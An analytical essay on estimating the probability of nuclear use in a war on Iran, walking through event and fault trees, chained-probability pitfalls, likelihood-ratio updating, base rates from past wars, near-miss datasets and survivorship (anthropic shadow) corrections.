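Each of the five routes is a series of steps, and nuclear use follows only if every step on at least one route happens. Engineers faced a similar problem when they needed the probability of a catastrophic nuclear reactor failure, which had hardly ever occurred. They drew the accident as a tree and estimated the probability of each step. A 1975 reactor study introduced such trees to the nuclear industry, according to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

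### Event trees and the chain rule

An event tree starts from one initiating event, here the strike, and branches forward into the things that could follow. At each fork the probabilities add up to 1, and each of them is conditional on everything that has already happened on that path. Multiplying along a path gives the probability of the whole path:

$$P(A_1 \text{ and } A_2 \text{ and } A_3) = P(A_1)\times P(A_2 \mid A_1)\times P(A_3 \mid A_1 \text{ and } A_2).$$

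This is the *chain rule*. It holds for any events, however closely related, so all the difficulty lies in finding the right conditional probabilities.

The probability of nuclear use is then the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. Adding them is correct only if no two paths can happen together. If two independent paths have chances of 30 and 40 percent, the chance of at least one is 58 percent, not 70, because the sum counts the cases where both happen twice. A simple way to avoid double counting is to end every path at the *first* nuclear detonation of the conflict, since only one detonation can be first.

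The method is most useful when the early steps have happened often and the last one never has. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford, illustrates this with the supersonic airliner Concorde in a chapter of *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021). Until July 2000 the Concorde had never had a fatal accident, so counting past fatal accidents would have given a risk of zero. That month a tyre burst and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. Concorde tyres had been failing 10 to 100 times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had pierced a tank. Hellman thinks analysing this chain might well have led to the plane being grounded in time.

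He also admits that war is harder to analyse than an aircraft, because crises come in degrees and depend on what people decide, whereas a pump usually either works or fails. There is no equivalent of the tyre data for the last steps before nuclear use. Estimates for those steps rely on judgement, which researchers often collect from panels of experts, as in the Carnegie Endowment workshops behind *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025).

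### Hellman's chain

In 2008 Hellman published what he believes was the first quantitative risk analysis of nuclear deterrence. He explains it in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2012). He estimated the yearly rate of full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia arising from a crisis over Cuba, itself a non-nuclear state with a nuclear-armed ally:

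$$\lambda_{\text{war}} = \lambda_{\text{start}} \times P_1 \times P_2 \times P_3.$$

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| $\lambda_{\text{start}}$: events that could start a Cuban crisis | 6% a year | Three in 50 years |
| $P_1$: such an event becomes a major crisis | 1/3 | One of the three did |
| $P_2$: the crisis leads to nuclear use | 10–50% | Judgement |
| $P_3$: nuclear use leads to full-scale war | 10–50% | Judgement |
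| Product | 0.02–0.5% a year | |

The three initiating events were the deployment of American missiles in Turkey from 1961, which led to the crisis of 1962; President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again; and the American plan for missile defences in Eastern Europe. For $P_2$, Hellman started from estimates by participants in the 1962 crisis. President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy put them at about 1 percent. Hellman discounted Bundy's figure because Kennedy's advisers had not known that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, and had given little thought to whether the Soviets had battlefield nuclear weapons on the island. He regards the result as a lower bound because it ignores every crisis that does not involve Cuba.

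The two historical terms in Hellman's calculation amount to a single observation, the crisis of 1962. He multiplies three events in 50 years by one crisis in three events, which gives one crisis in 50 years, or 2 percent a year. If he had counted six events, the rate would have been 12 percent a year and the chance of a crisis one in six, so the product would still be 2 percent a year. In his later chapter, he recommends estimating the rate of major crises directly, because fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias.

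The judgements matter more. In the same chapter, Hellman recalls his 2008 range for $P_2$ as 1 to 50 percent, but the handout gives 10 to 50 percent. Using 1 percent instead of 10 would lower the bottom of the final range from 0.02 to 0.002 percent a year.

An estimate for a particular strike can omit $\lambda_{\text{start}}$ because the initiating event has already happened. Hellman's chain up to nuclear use then reduces to $P_1 \times P_2$, which is between 3 and 17 percent. This probability is very different from the yearly rate, although both come from the same inputs. It does not apply to Iran, because no second nuclear power is defending the target.

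Hellman has since moved away from multiplying a long chain of probabilities. In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020) he estimates the risk of full-scale nuclear war only to an order of magnitude. He rejects 10 percent a year as almost surely too high and 0.1 percent as apparently too low, which leaves about 1 percent. That is between 2 and 50 times the result of his chain, though it covers all crises, not just Cuban ones.

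### Samotsvety's chain

Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group, estimated a chain that starts from an actual war on a non-nuclear state. The group did this in October 2022 to help people decide whether to leave London. It estimated each of three steps twice, once allowing a month for the step and once allowing a year.

| Step | Chance within a month | Running product | Chance within a year | Running product |
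|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia uses a nuclear weapon in Ukraine | 5.3% | 5.3% | 16% | 16% |
| Nuclear conflict spreads beyond Ukraine | 2.5% | 0.13% | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| A nuclear weapon hits London | 14% | 0.02% | 23% | 0.36% |

The longer window raises no step's probability more than fourfold, but it raises the final product about eighteenfold. An estimate for a chain therefore needs a time limit on every step.

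The first number is the group's estimate of how likely the attacker of a non-nuclear state is to use nuclear weapons. The forecasters reached it by judgement, without breaking it down further. They weighed Russia's battlefield losses against the small military value of a nuclear strike and the likely reaction of countries such as India. They used the chain only to estimate the consequences of a first detonation.

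As a check, Samotsvety also asked its forecasters directly for the chance that a nuclear weapon would hit London in October. Their answer was 0.066 percent, more than three times the 0.019 percent they got by multiplying the monthly steps. Nuño Sempere, who wrote up the results, points out that the forecasters contradicted themselves, because the product also covers cases where the steps are spread over up to three months and so should be the higher figure. He trusts the product more and considers a threefold gap fairly normal for events this unlikely. He is probably right, since people can't easily tell 0.02 percent from 0.07 percent, but this also makes the second digit of any such figure unreliable.

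### Fourteen ways to start a nuclear war

Both of these calculations follow a single path. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, tried to cover them all. They used a *fault tree*, which starts from the outcome and works backward to the combinations of events that could produce it. Their outcome is one state attacking another with nuclear weapons, and it has two main branches:

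$$\lambda_{NW} = \lambda_T P_T + \lambda_F P_F.$$

Here $\lambda_T$ is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, and $P_T$ is the chance that a given threat does. $\lambda_F$ is the rate at which a state falsely believes it is under nuclear attack, and $P_F$ is the chance that it then retaliates.

The deliberate branch has six scenarios. It can begin with a crisis without fighting, a proxy war, or a war in which a nuclear-armed state is a main belligerent, and each of these can escalate intentionally or inadvertently. The false-belief branch has eight. Four begin with a real detonation that another state misreads: an unauthorised detonation, a terrorist attack with a home-made bomb, an accident on a state's own soil, or an accident on foreign soil. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a scientific rocket launch,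 human error, or a technical fault.

The war on Iran belongs among the direct wars, because the United States and Israel are main belligerents. Most of the first three routes and the accidents fit within the model's fourteen scenarios. The fourth route has no scenario of its own, because none of the fourteen involves a state building a bomb in response to an attack. Baum and colleagues say that others can add scenarios.

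"A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War" puts no probabilities into its model, because doing so would take considerable guesswork and the results would probably be quite wrong. It offers a dataset of 60 historical incidents as a first step. It also explains why the model's terms move together. High tension makes wars and crises more frequent and makes a deliberate strike more likely in each of them. It also produces more of certain kinds of false alarm and makes leaders readier to believe one. Each of these two routes to nuclear war has a rate found by multiplying two terms, so if tension doubles all four terms, the total rate quadruples.

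Baum and colleagues also model the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons, in more detail. They treat a government's inclination to use them and its threshold for doing so as uncertain quantities. The probability of use is the chance that the inclination exceeds the threshold. A severe threat raises the inclination. Low-yield nuclear weapons may lower the threshold, and good conventional alternatives may raise it. If conventional bombs failed at Pickaxe Mountain, the threshold for using nuclear weapons there might fall.

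### A worked example

Suppose the United States resumes large-scale bombing of Iran, and we want to estimate the chance that anybody uses a nuclear weapon in the conflict within five years. The tree below follows three of the five routes, and all its numbers are invented. It first splits on whether the fighting grows into a large war (30 percent) or stays limited (70 percent), and each path ends in the first nuclear detonation.

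| Route | Steps after the strike | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker turns to a nuclear weapon | Large war (0.3) × conventional bombs fail against a site the president wants destroyed (0.4) × he orders a nuclear strike (0.01) | 0.12% |
| Retaliation threatens Israel's survival | Large war (0.3) × enough missiles get through to endanger the state (0.02) × Israel uses a nuclear weapon (0.1) | 0.06% |
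| Iran builds a bomb | Limited war (0.7) × Iran has a bomb within five years (0.1) × Iran uses it, or an enemy uses one to destroy it (0.02) | 0.14% |
| Total | | 0.32% |

The estimated risk of nuclear use is about 1 in 300. The path through an Iranian bomb contributes the most because it starts from the more probable branch, even though its last step is fairly unlikely.

The total depends far more on the president's decision than on the chance of a large war. Doubling the chance of a large war to 60 percent raises the total only to 0.44 percent, because a limited war becomes less likely, which also makes the third path less likely. If the president would order a nuclear strike in 10 percent of such cases instead of 1 percent, the total is 1.4 percent, and if he would do so in 0.1 percent of them, it is 0.21 percent. An analyst who is unsure of all three final steps by a factor of ten in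 either direction has to report a range from 0.03 to 3.2 percent. There are no data on those steps, so better intelligence about, say, the number of Iranian missiles would do little to narrow the range.

Long chains make this worse. Five steps at 10 percent each give

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

or 1 in 100,000. At 1 percent each they give 1 in 10 billion. Two analysts who differ by a factor of ten about every step therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 about the result, and they may not even feel that they disagree much, since both think each step is unlikely. Smaller differences add up too. At 20 percent a step, the result is 1 in 3,125, which is 32 times as high as at 10 percent.

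The 1 in 10 billion figure is not credible, because the chance that the analyst has made a mistake is much larger. A product that small mostly reflects the analyst's confidence in the tree. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the tree leaves out something important, and that nuclear use would then have a probability of 1 percent. This alone adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk, a million times the calculated figure.

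### Four errors

**Omitted paths.** The example includes an Iranian bomb only after a limited war, but Iran might also build one after a large war, when its motive would be stronger and its enemies more frightened. If that path has a 15 percent chance of a bomb and a 4 percent chance of use, it adds $0.3 \times 0.15 \times 0.04$, or 0.18 percent, which raises the total from 0.32 to 0.50 percent. Leaving out a path always makes the result too low, and readers can't detect the omission from the remaining numbers.

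The same thing can happen in professional work. Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, asked twenty experts and forecasters about a nuclear exchange between the United States and China before 2030. They combined the answers in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events with arrows pointing to it. All the arrows from regional crises run through one event, the deployment of American nuclear weapons in the Indo-Pacific. The risk of an exchange is 3.4 percent with such a deployment and 1.1 percent without it. If China takes control of Taiwan by force, the chance of a deployment rises to 38 percent, and the risk of an exchange becomes

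$$0.38 \times 3.4\% + 0.62 \times 1.1\% \approx 2.0\%.$$

The second term is hard to accept because it implies that if China has seized Taiwan and the United States has not deployed nuclear weapons, the risk is the same 1.1 percent as in a region at peace. A war between the two countries could surely become nuclear in other ways, such as through a strike on Chinese command systems. Hu and colleagues list cyber operations, attacks on leaders and failures of early warning among the pathways they left out, and ask readers to use the figures to compare dangers, not as standalone estimates. But the network has no arrow by which a war over Taiwan could raise the risk directly, so even the comparison between Taiwan and the other crises covers only their effect on deployments.

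**Steps treated as independent.** Often one cause drives several steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that nuclear use requires a leader to widen a war, to reject a ceasefire and to order a nuclear strike. Nine leaders in ten are cautious and would take each step with a probability of 5 percent. One in ten is reckless and would take each with a probability of 50 percent. Averaged over all leaders, every step then has a probability of 9.5 percent, and multiplying three of these gives 0.09 percent. The correct calculation handles the two kinds of leader separately:

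$$0.9 \times 0.05^3 + 0.1 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.0126.$$

That is 1.3 percent, about 15 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the reckless leader. Tension, which Baum and colleagues discuss, can act as a common cause in the same way, and so can a second war elsewhere. Hu and colleagues treat their regional crises as independent, but warn that the risk when several happen at once may be much greater than the sum of the separate scenarios.

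**An analyst may adjust the probabilities too little** even when they know that the steps are connected. In the example just given, a leader who has widened the war and rejected the ceasefire has a 92 percent chance of being the reckless kind, so the probability of the last step should be 46 percent, not the 9.5 percent that applies to the average leader. Raising the second step to 15 percent and the third to 20 may seem like a large adjustment, but the product is 0.29 percent, still less than a quarter of the correct figure.

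In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky identifies this mistake in a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50 percent chance, and multiplied them to get about 2 percent. Once Trump had passed four stages, he had a 25 percent chance of passing the other two by Silver's numbers, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. His early success was evidence of a strength that also helped him in the later stages, and such evidence is hard to account for while it is still hypothetical.

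Nuclear escalation is even harder to imagine. One of Samotsvety's forecasters worried about the group's chained probabilities for this reason, since after a first nuclear strike diplomacy would already have failed and nobody knows how governments would react. Taking earlier steps into account can also lower the estimate. The same forecaster noted that Ukraine had crossed several of Russia's declared red lines, with raids into Belgorod and strikes on Crimea, without any nuclear response. Each crossing is a step towards nuclear use on an escalation chain, but it is also evidence that Russia's real threshold is higher than its declared one.

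**Splitting too finely.** People tend to give moderate probabilities and avoid numbers such as 99 percent, so every extra step shrinks the product. Take the 1 percent chance in the worked example that the president orders a nuclear strike once conventional bombs have failed. An analyst could divide it into five smaller steps:

- he asks for nuclear options
- the military offers one that might work
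- he rejects further bombing
- he rejects a raid
- he gives the order

If a 1 percent estimate is split into five steps, their probabilities must average about 40 percent each to multiply back to 1 percent. An estimate of 30 percent for each step sounds equally reasonable but gives 0.24 percent. Ten steps at 50 percent each give 0.1 percent, even though no single estimate looks wrong.

Hellman's fourth term, $P_3$, may count the final escalation a second time. Kennedy gave odds of *war*, and Hellman notes that Kennedy's evacuation order to the families of White House staff suggests he meant full-scale nuclear war. If so, $P_2$ already includes the final escalation. Hellman kept $P_3$ to avoid seeming alarmist. Without it, his estimate would be 0.2 to 1 percent a year, 2 to 10 times as high.

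A rule of thumb that Samotsvety's forecasters quote has the same weakness. The rule is never to go below 5 percent when a decision depends on one person, because outsiders know so little about that person's constraints and incentives. The minimum is 5 percent if the rule is applied once to the whole question of nuclear use, but 0.0125 percent if it is applied to three successive decisions by the same leader and the results are multiplied, so the rule can't be sensible in both cases.

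Yudkowsky concludes that people should not reason in multiplied stages. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, whose estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016). He replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps, that his subject had one main path, and that listing steps forces people to think about problems they would otherwise overlook. He adds that businesses routinely use the method to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and get better results than by guessing the overall rate. Kaufman is right that these errors can all be avoided. His business example is less helpful to the nuclear analyst, because a company can correct each step after seeing thousands of visitors, which nobody can do for a nuclear chain.

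*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* warns of the opposite error, inflating a probability by listing many alternative ways for something to happen. Twenty far-fetched routes at 0.5 percent each add up to 10 percent. Analysts who fear omitting paths can easily overcorrect in this way, and readers may accept the result because people tend to find detailed stories more plausible than they should.

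The product of the step probabilities is therefore most useful when compared with a direct estimate of the same event. When the two differ a lot, looking for the step responsible is often more informative than either number.

### Starting from odds

The other common method has no chain. The analyst starts with a prior probability of nuclear use, converts it into odds and multiplies by a factor for each warning sign. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20 percent is 0.25. The factor for an indicator $E$ is the *likelihood ratio*:

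$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{nuclear use})}{P(E \mid \text{no nuclear use})}.$$

If leaders evacuate the capital in 50% of wars that end in nuclear use and 5% of wars that do not (invented figures), an evacuation multiplies the odds of nuclear use by ten. Reassuring news multiplies the odds by a factor below 1. The method suits a fast-moving war because analysts can update the estimate with each piece of news without redrawing a tree.

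*Probability of Tactical Nuclear Weapon Use in a US-Israeli Coalition Conflict* (2026), a paper self-published on the research repository Zenodo, applies this to Iran as of 18 March, less than three weeks into the second campaign. It starts from a prior of 3 percent and multiplies the odds by seven factors, including the depletion of missile interceptors, leaders escalating to divert attention from other troubles, signals from China and Russia, and the threat to Taiwan. This gives a 57 percent chance that the United States or Israel uses a tactical nuclear weapon. After a sensitivity analysis and a critical review, the paper gives a final range of 25 to 55 percent.

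Going from 3 to 57 percent raises the odds from 0.031 to 1.33, a factor of about 43. Spread evenly over seven indicators, that is only about 1.7 each. Few people would object to the claim that an interceptor shortage multiplies the odds of nuclear use by 1.7. The whole result depends on whether the seven factors are separate evidence.

The way to test this is to ask whether an indicator would still tell the analyst anything new once the others are known. Strictly, the likelihood ratio of a second indicator $E_2$ should be conditional on the first:

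$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{nuclear use})}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \text{no nuclear use})}.$$

Interceptor depletion and the threat to Taiwan fail the test. The United States would want some of the same interceptors to defend its forces against China, so a long war in Iran that uses up the stocks also makes Taiwan look more exposed. Suppose that once stocks run low, the threat to Taiwan grows in 90 percent of the wars that end in nuclear use and in 80 percent of those that do not. The second factor is then 1.1 instead of 1.7. Chinese signalling overlaps with both, since Taiwan is one of the main things China could signal about. Diversion looks more separate because it depends on a leader's domestic troubles, though a war that is going badly would add to those too.

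The number of truly separate factors makes a large difference to the answer, assuming each has the average size of 1.7:

| Separate factors | Probability of nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 7 | 57% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 1 | 5% |

If depletion, signalling and Taiwan count as one factor and the other four are independent, there are five factors and the estimate falls to 31 percent. That is near the bottom of the paper's revised range, even though assuming the other four are independent favours a higher estimate.

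The paper's 3 percent prior may also partly account for interceptor depletion already, because it is set at the sixth week of the war, and six weeks of missile defence normally runs down interceptors. *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts US stocks at fewer than 1,000 Patriot interceptors and about 250 longer-range THAAD interceptors after the fighting resumed. It also reports that the defences had mostly worked and that Iranian attacks had not reduced American operations. Such a shortage is a reason to worry about the next war, but it is weak evidence that the United States is close to using a nuclear weapon in this one.

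The paper multiplies the warning signs together but treats the things that hold leaders back as yes-or-no conditions and discusses them in words, so they do not enter the multiplication as factors below 1. Two restraining factors as strong as the average warning sign would cancel two of the five separate factors and lower the estimate to 13 percent. The prior matters just as much. With all seven factors in place, a prior of 0.3 percent lowers the estimate from 57 percent to 11 percent.

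The paper also estimates a 30 to 50 percent chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine if the United States or Israel used them in Iran. Multiplied by about 40 percent, the midpoint of the paper's main estimate, this implies a 12 to 20 percent chance that both wars turn nuclear, which is a reason to doubt the estimates. The paper presents the variables and warning signs it identifies as more valuable than its percentages. The variables are worth watching, but their likelihood ratios remain guesses, because calculating each numerator requires knowing how often a sign appears before nuclear use in a war like this one, and there has never been such a case.

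## What can history supply when the event has not happened?

An event tree is weakest at the last steps before nuclear use, for which there are no data, and the obvious place to look for some is the record of past wars. The United States used nuclear weapons twice within a week in August 1945, against Japan, which had none. Since then eight more states have built the bomb and there have been many crises, but nobody has used one again. *How Dangerous?* (Gavin 2020) stresses this in arguing against nuclear alarmism. Few people expected it. *Just Like Yesterday* (2023) recalls that many people at the start of the nuclear age feared a nuclear war would come quickly unless governments banned the weapons or put them under international control.

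The only nuclear attacks in history hit a non-nuclear state, and no later war between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state has led to another nuclear attack. How useful this record is for estimating the risk from the next military strike depends on which past wars resemble that strike.

### Eight wars

The table lists eight wars since 1945 between a nuclear-armed state and an opponent without nuclear weapons. The evidence for the first six comes from Baum and colleagues' incident dataset, which ends in January 2018. The evidence for Ukraine and Iran comes from Bunn's lecture and Davenport's reporting.

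| War | Nuclear-armed side | Opponent | What happened on the nuclear side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950–53 | United States | North Korea, China | The Joint Chiefs drafted an order for nuclear attacks on Manchuria if China launched air strikes from there |
| Suez, 1956 | Britain | Egypt | The Soviet premier warned that the fighting could lead to a "third world war" |
| Vietnam, to 1973 | United States | North Vietnam | Commanders studied nuclear weapons for the defence of the base at Khe Sanh |
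| Arab-Israeli war, 1973 | Israel | Egypt, Syria | By one eyewitness account, the defence minister proposed a demonstration and the prime minister refused |
| Falklands, 1982 | Britain | Argentina | Two carriers sailed with nuclear depth charges, which Britain later sent home |
| Gulf War, 1990–91 | United States | Iraq | The defence secretary commissioned a study of nuclear strikes on the Iraqi army |
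| Ukraine, since 2022 | Russia | Ukraine | US agencies saw a 50 percent chance of nuclear use if Ukraine threatened Crimea |
| Iran, 2025–26 | United States, Israel | Iran | Trump threatened to destroy a "whole civilization", then ruled out nuclear use |

Another analyst could reasonably choose different wars. Of those listed here, only the wars over Suez, Ukraine and Iran began with a nuclear-armed state attacking a non-nuclear one. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the Falklands, and the United States entered the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Kuwait after others had started them. The list also leaves out the Six-Day War of 1967, when Israeli teams assembled makeshift nuclear bombs, apparently without orders, as well as the Soviet war in Afghanistan and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

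According to *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), scholars tend to treat nuclear crises as sharing a common logic, but disagree about what it is.

### Estimating from zero

Eight wars without nuclear use do not make the probability zero, any more than the Concorde's clean record made it safe. Suppose that nuclear use has the same chance $p$ in every war on the list, and that the wars are independent. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's solution was to start by treating every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and then to weight each value by how well it predicts the record. A clean record in $n$ wars has probability $(1-p)^n$, so the weighted average is

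$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\,(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp}=\frac{1}{n+2}.$$

For eight wars without nuclear use, this gives 10 percent. If nuclear use occurred in $s$ of the $n$ wars, the formula becomes $(s+1)/(n+2)$. This is the same as adding two imaginary wars to the record, one with nuclear use and one without.

The *Jeffreys prior*, which takes its name from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, puts more of the starting weight on values near 0 and 1. It amounts to adding half an imaginary war of each kind:

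$$\frac{s+\tfrac12}{n+1}.$$

For eight wars without nuclear use, the result is 5.6 percent. Neither starting point is more correct, but with so few wars the choice between them can nearly halve the estimate.

The exact 95 percent upper bound needs no starting weights. It is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have had only a 5 percent chance:

$$(1-p)^8=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/8}\approx 0.31.$$

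If the true chance were above 31 percent per war, eight clean wars in a row would have been a surprise. (For long records, $3/n$ is a good approximation to the bound. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. For eight wars it gives 37.5 percent, which is too high.)

The next table shows the results of the three methods for other reference classes. The class of 30 wars represents a broad list that includes most of the smaller campaigns by nuclear-armed states.

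| Reference class | Nuclear use | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wars that a nuclear-armed state began by attacking | 0 in 3 | 20% | 12.5% | 63% |
| The eight wars above | 0 in 8 | 10% | 5.6% | 31% |
| The generous list | 0 in 30 | 3.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| The eight wars and the war against Japan | 1 in 9 | 18% | 15% | 43% |
| Years from 1946 to 2025 | 0 in 80 | 1.2% | 0.6% | 3.7% |
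| Years from 1945 to 2025 | 1 in 81 | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Laplace's rule gives anything from 1.2 to 20 percent, depending only on the choice of reference class. Some of the variation is just a difference in units, because the first four rows give a chance per war and the last two a chance per year. Eight wars in 80 years is one per decade, so 10 percent per war is about 1 percent a year, close to the 1.2 percent in the table. The yearly figure averages over many years without such a war, so it is too low for a year that begins with the bombing of Iran. The per-war figure is more relevant to someone assessing a strike, but it is based on far less data.

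Forecasters disagree about which past events to count. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to estimate several nuclear risks and collected their written arguments. Some used a base rate of one or two hostile nuclear uses in 77 years, depending on whether they counted Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately. Others excluded the Second World War as an outlier and counted zero events. One team reported that the choice changed its estimates by "an order of magnitude, or even more".

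It seems better to leave the atomic bombings of 1945 out of the count, although they show that the first government to have nuclear weapons used them in a costly war against an enemy that could not retaliate with its own. Baum and colleagues think the bombings are weak evidence about the present risk, because the United States invented the weapon in the middle of that war, which cannot happen again, and because no other country could retaliate. For an attack on a non-nuclear state, though, the lack of retaliation makes 1945 more comparable. The large differences are that other states now have the bomb and that a president who used it would be breaking a restraint of eight decades.

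The eight wars are not independent trials, although the formulas assume they are. Scouras argues that frequencies are a poor way to estimate the risk of nuclear attack, because a first use and the reaction to it would change the chance of another. Restraint may likewise make later use less likely. If Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea, Nixon might have found it easier to use them in Vietnam. If earlier restraint did influence later decisions, the eight wars provide less information than eight independent trials would.

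A bigger problem is that Laplace's rule ignores everything else people know. It gives a 10 percent chance to anything that did not happen in those eight wars, including the conquest of the nuclear-armed state by its opponent. An analyst who already thinks nuclear use is unlikely can include that belief in the starting weights. If the analyst starts with the equivalent of one use in 100 imaginary wars, or 1 percent, adding the eight real wars lowers the estimate to $1/108$, or 0.93 percent.

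The record hardly moves that analyst because small probabilities all predict it about equally well:

| True chance of nuclear use per war | Chance of eight clean wars |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 3% | 78% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 31% | 5% |

History is therefore decent evidence against the claim that a third of such wars turn nuclear, but it provides almost no evidence on whether the figure is 0.1 or 1 percent. Most serious disagreement about Iran is in that range.

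### Near misses

One way to get more out of the historical record is to count the times when nuclear use might have happened. Baum and colleagues attempted this with a dataset of 60 incidents. One is the Second World War, so the other 59 did not end in nuclear use.

| Kind of incident | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate escalation in a war or crisis | 29 | Plans for nuclear strikes on China in the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 |
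| Inadvertent escalation | 5 | The US Navy's attempt to force up a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo, 1962 |
| Accidents, loss of control, and groups seeking a bomb | 11 | The fall of two bombs from a damaged American aircraft in North Carolina, 1961 |
| False alarms | 15 | A training tape that looked like a Soviet attack, 1979 |

Baum and colleagues warn against reading much into the numbers. They searched harder for some kinds of incident than for others, and they probably found more American cases because the United States is relatively open about its past. The incidents also vary widely in seriousness. In one, a bear in Minnesota was mistaken for an intruder, the wrong alarm sounded at a base in Wisconsin, and planes headed for the runway. In another, the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist.

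Some of the institute's forecasters turned such lists into a probability by giving each near miss a chance of ending in nuclear war. The arithmetic is easy. The dataset has 59 incidents in about 72 years, or 0.82 a year. If the average incident had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the risk was about 0.8 percent a year, and if it had a 0.1 percent chance, the risk was about 0.08 percent. The clean record limits the average chance to about 5 percent, since

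$$(1-0.05)^{59}\approx 0.05,$$

but everything below that is open. The list has replaced a guess about wars with a guess about incidents. It also tempts people to add minor cases without lowering the average chance to match.

Historians disagree about that average. Chatham House, a London think tank, concluded from declassified documents, testimony and interviews that the world has been lucky, and that individuals repeatedly prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. The standard example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 did not pass on a satellite warning of a missile from the United States because he believed it was false. The satellite had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Tertrais (2017), in *“On the brink”—really?*, rejects luck as the explanation for the record. He finds that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been careful, with rare exceptions,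 and that none of the incidents came very close to nuclear use, and some were very distant from it.

Both sides can cite the same events. When the training tape ran in 1979, American missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off, which one side can cite as evidence of danger. The other can reply that the second source of warning did its job, because officers checked the radars and satellites, found no sign of an attack and ended the alert after six minutes. The submarine case of 1962 is harder to place because accounts differ. In the more dramatic one, the captain wanted to fire his nuclear torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. The submarine's communications officer later said that Arkhipov did calm the captain but that the crew never came close to firing on purpose.

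To settle the argument, historians would have to establish what stopped each incident and how many other safeguards were still in place when it stopped. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm has to get past three independent checks and that each check misses one alarm in ten. Out of 1,000 alarms, 900 would stop at the first check, 90 at the second and 9 at the third, and one would get through. A record like that would support Tertrais. If instead nearly as many alarms reached the last check as stopped at the first, the checks must be failing together, and Chatham House would be right to talk about luck. It would also help to know whether the person who stopped an incident was following their training, because a safeguard that depends on one officer's character may not be there next time.

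We can't make this comparison from the public record, because history books rarely include alarms that stop at the first check. A State Department official wrote after the 1979 incident that such false alerts were "not a rare occurrence", so the missing numbers probably exist in military files. The worst incidents may be missing as well. The Soviet torpedo incident became public only in 2002, 40 years after it happened. The political scientist Andrew Bennett makes the same point about classified cases, but thinks that a fuller list of close calls could help set a lower bound on the risk. That list would give a minimum number of close calls, but estimating the risk also requires the chance that each one ends in nuclear use.

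Only part of this record bears on a strike on a non-nuclear state. Nearly all the false alarms concerned an attack by another nuclear power, and Iran is not one. Cases in which a government considered using a nuclear weapon on an opponent that had none, and decided against it, are more useful, but how reassuring they are depends on the government's reasons. In 1968 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told President Johnson that nobody would recommend nuclear weapons in South Vietnam "because of terrain and other conditions" there. His point was about the weapons' usefulness, so it gives little reassurance about a target such as Pickaxe Mountain, where a president might think only a nuclear weapon would work. Meir's reported refusal in 1973 is more reassuring, because her country was in serious danger at the time. The eight wars therefore deserve unequal weight. Britain's restraint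 against Argentina, for example, is weak evidence about what a government would do if it saw a real use for the weapon.

### The survivors do the counting

If a nuclear war had killed everyone, nobody would be here to enter it in the record. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that for this reason people underestimate the risk of catastrophes that could wipe out humanity. They write mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. Let $P$ be the chance that a catastrophe occurred in some past period and $Q$ the chance that humans survive one. Among the possible histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe is

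$$\frac{PQ}{1-P+PQ}.$$

With $P = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.1$, this is 9 percent. The catastrophe had a 50 percent chance of happening but appears in only one in eleven of the histories that anyone can study, so survivors would underestimate its probability by a factor of 5.5.

If $Q = 1$, the expression is simply $P$ and no correction is needed. This is true of a single regional detonation, because a nuclear attack on an Iranian mountain, or even on Tel Aviv, would leave billions of people to record it. The 80 years without such an attack are therefore a fair sample in this respect, and "we wouldn't be here otherwise" is not a reason to raise an estimate for Iran. That argument could matter for the later branches of a tree, where a first detonation leads to a war between major nuclear powers.

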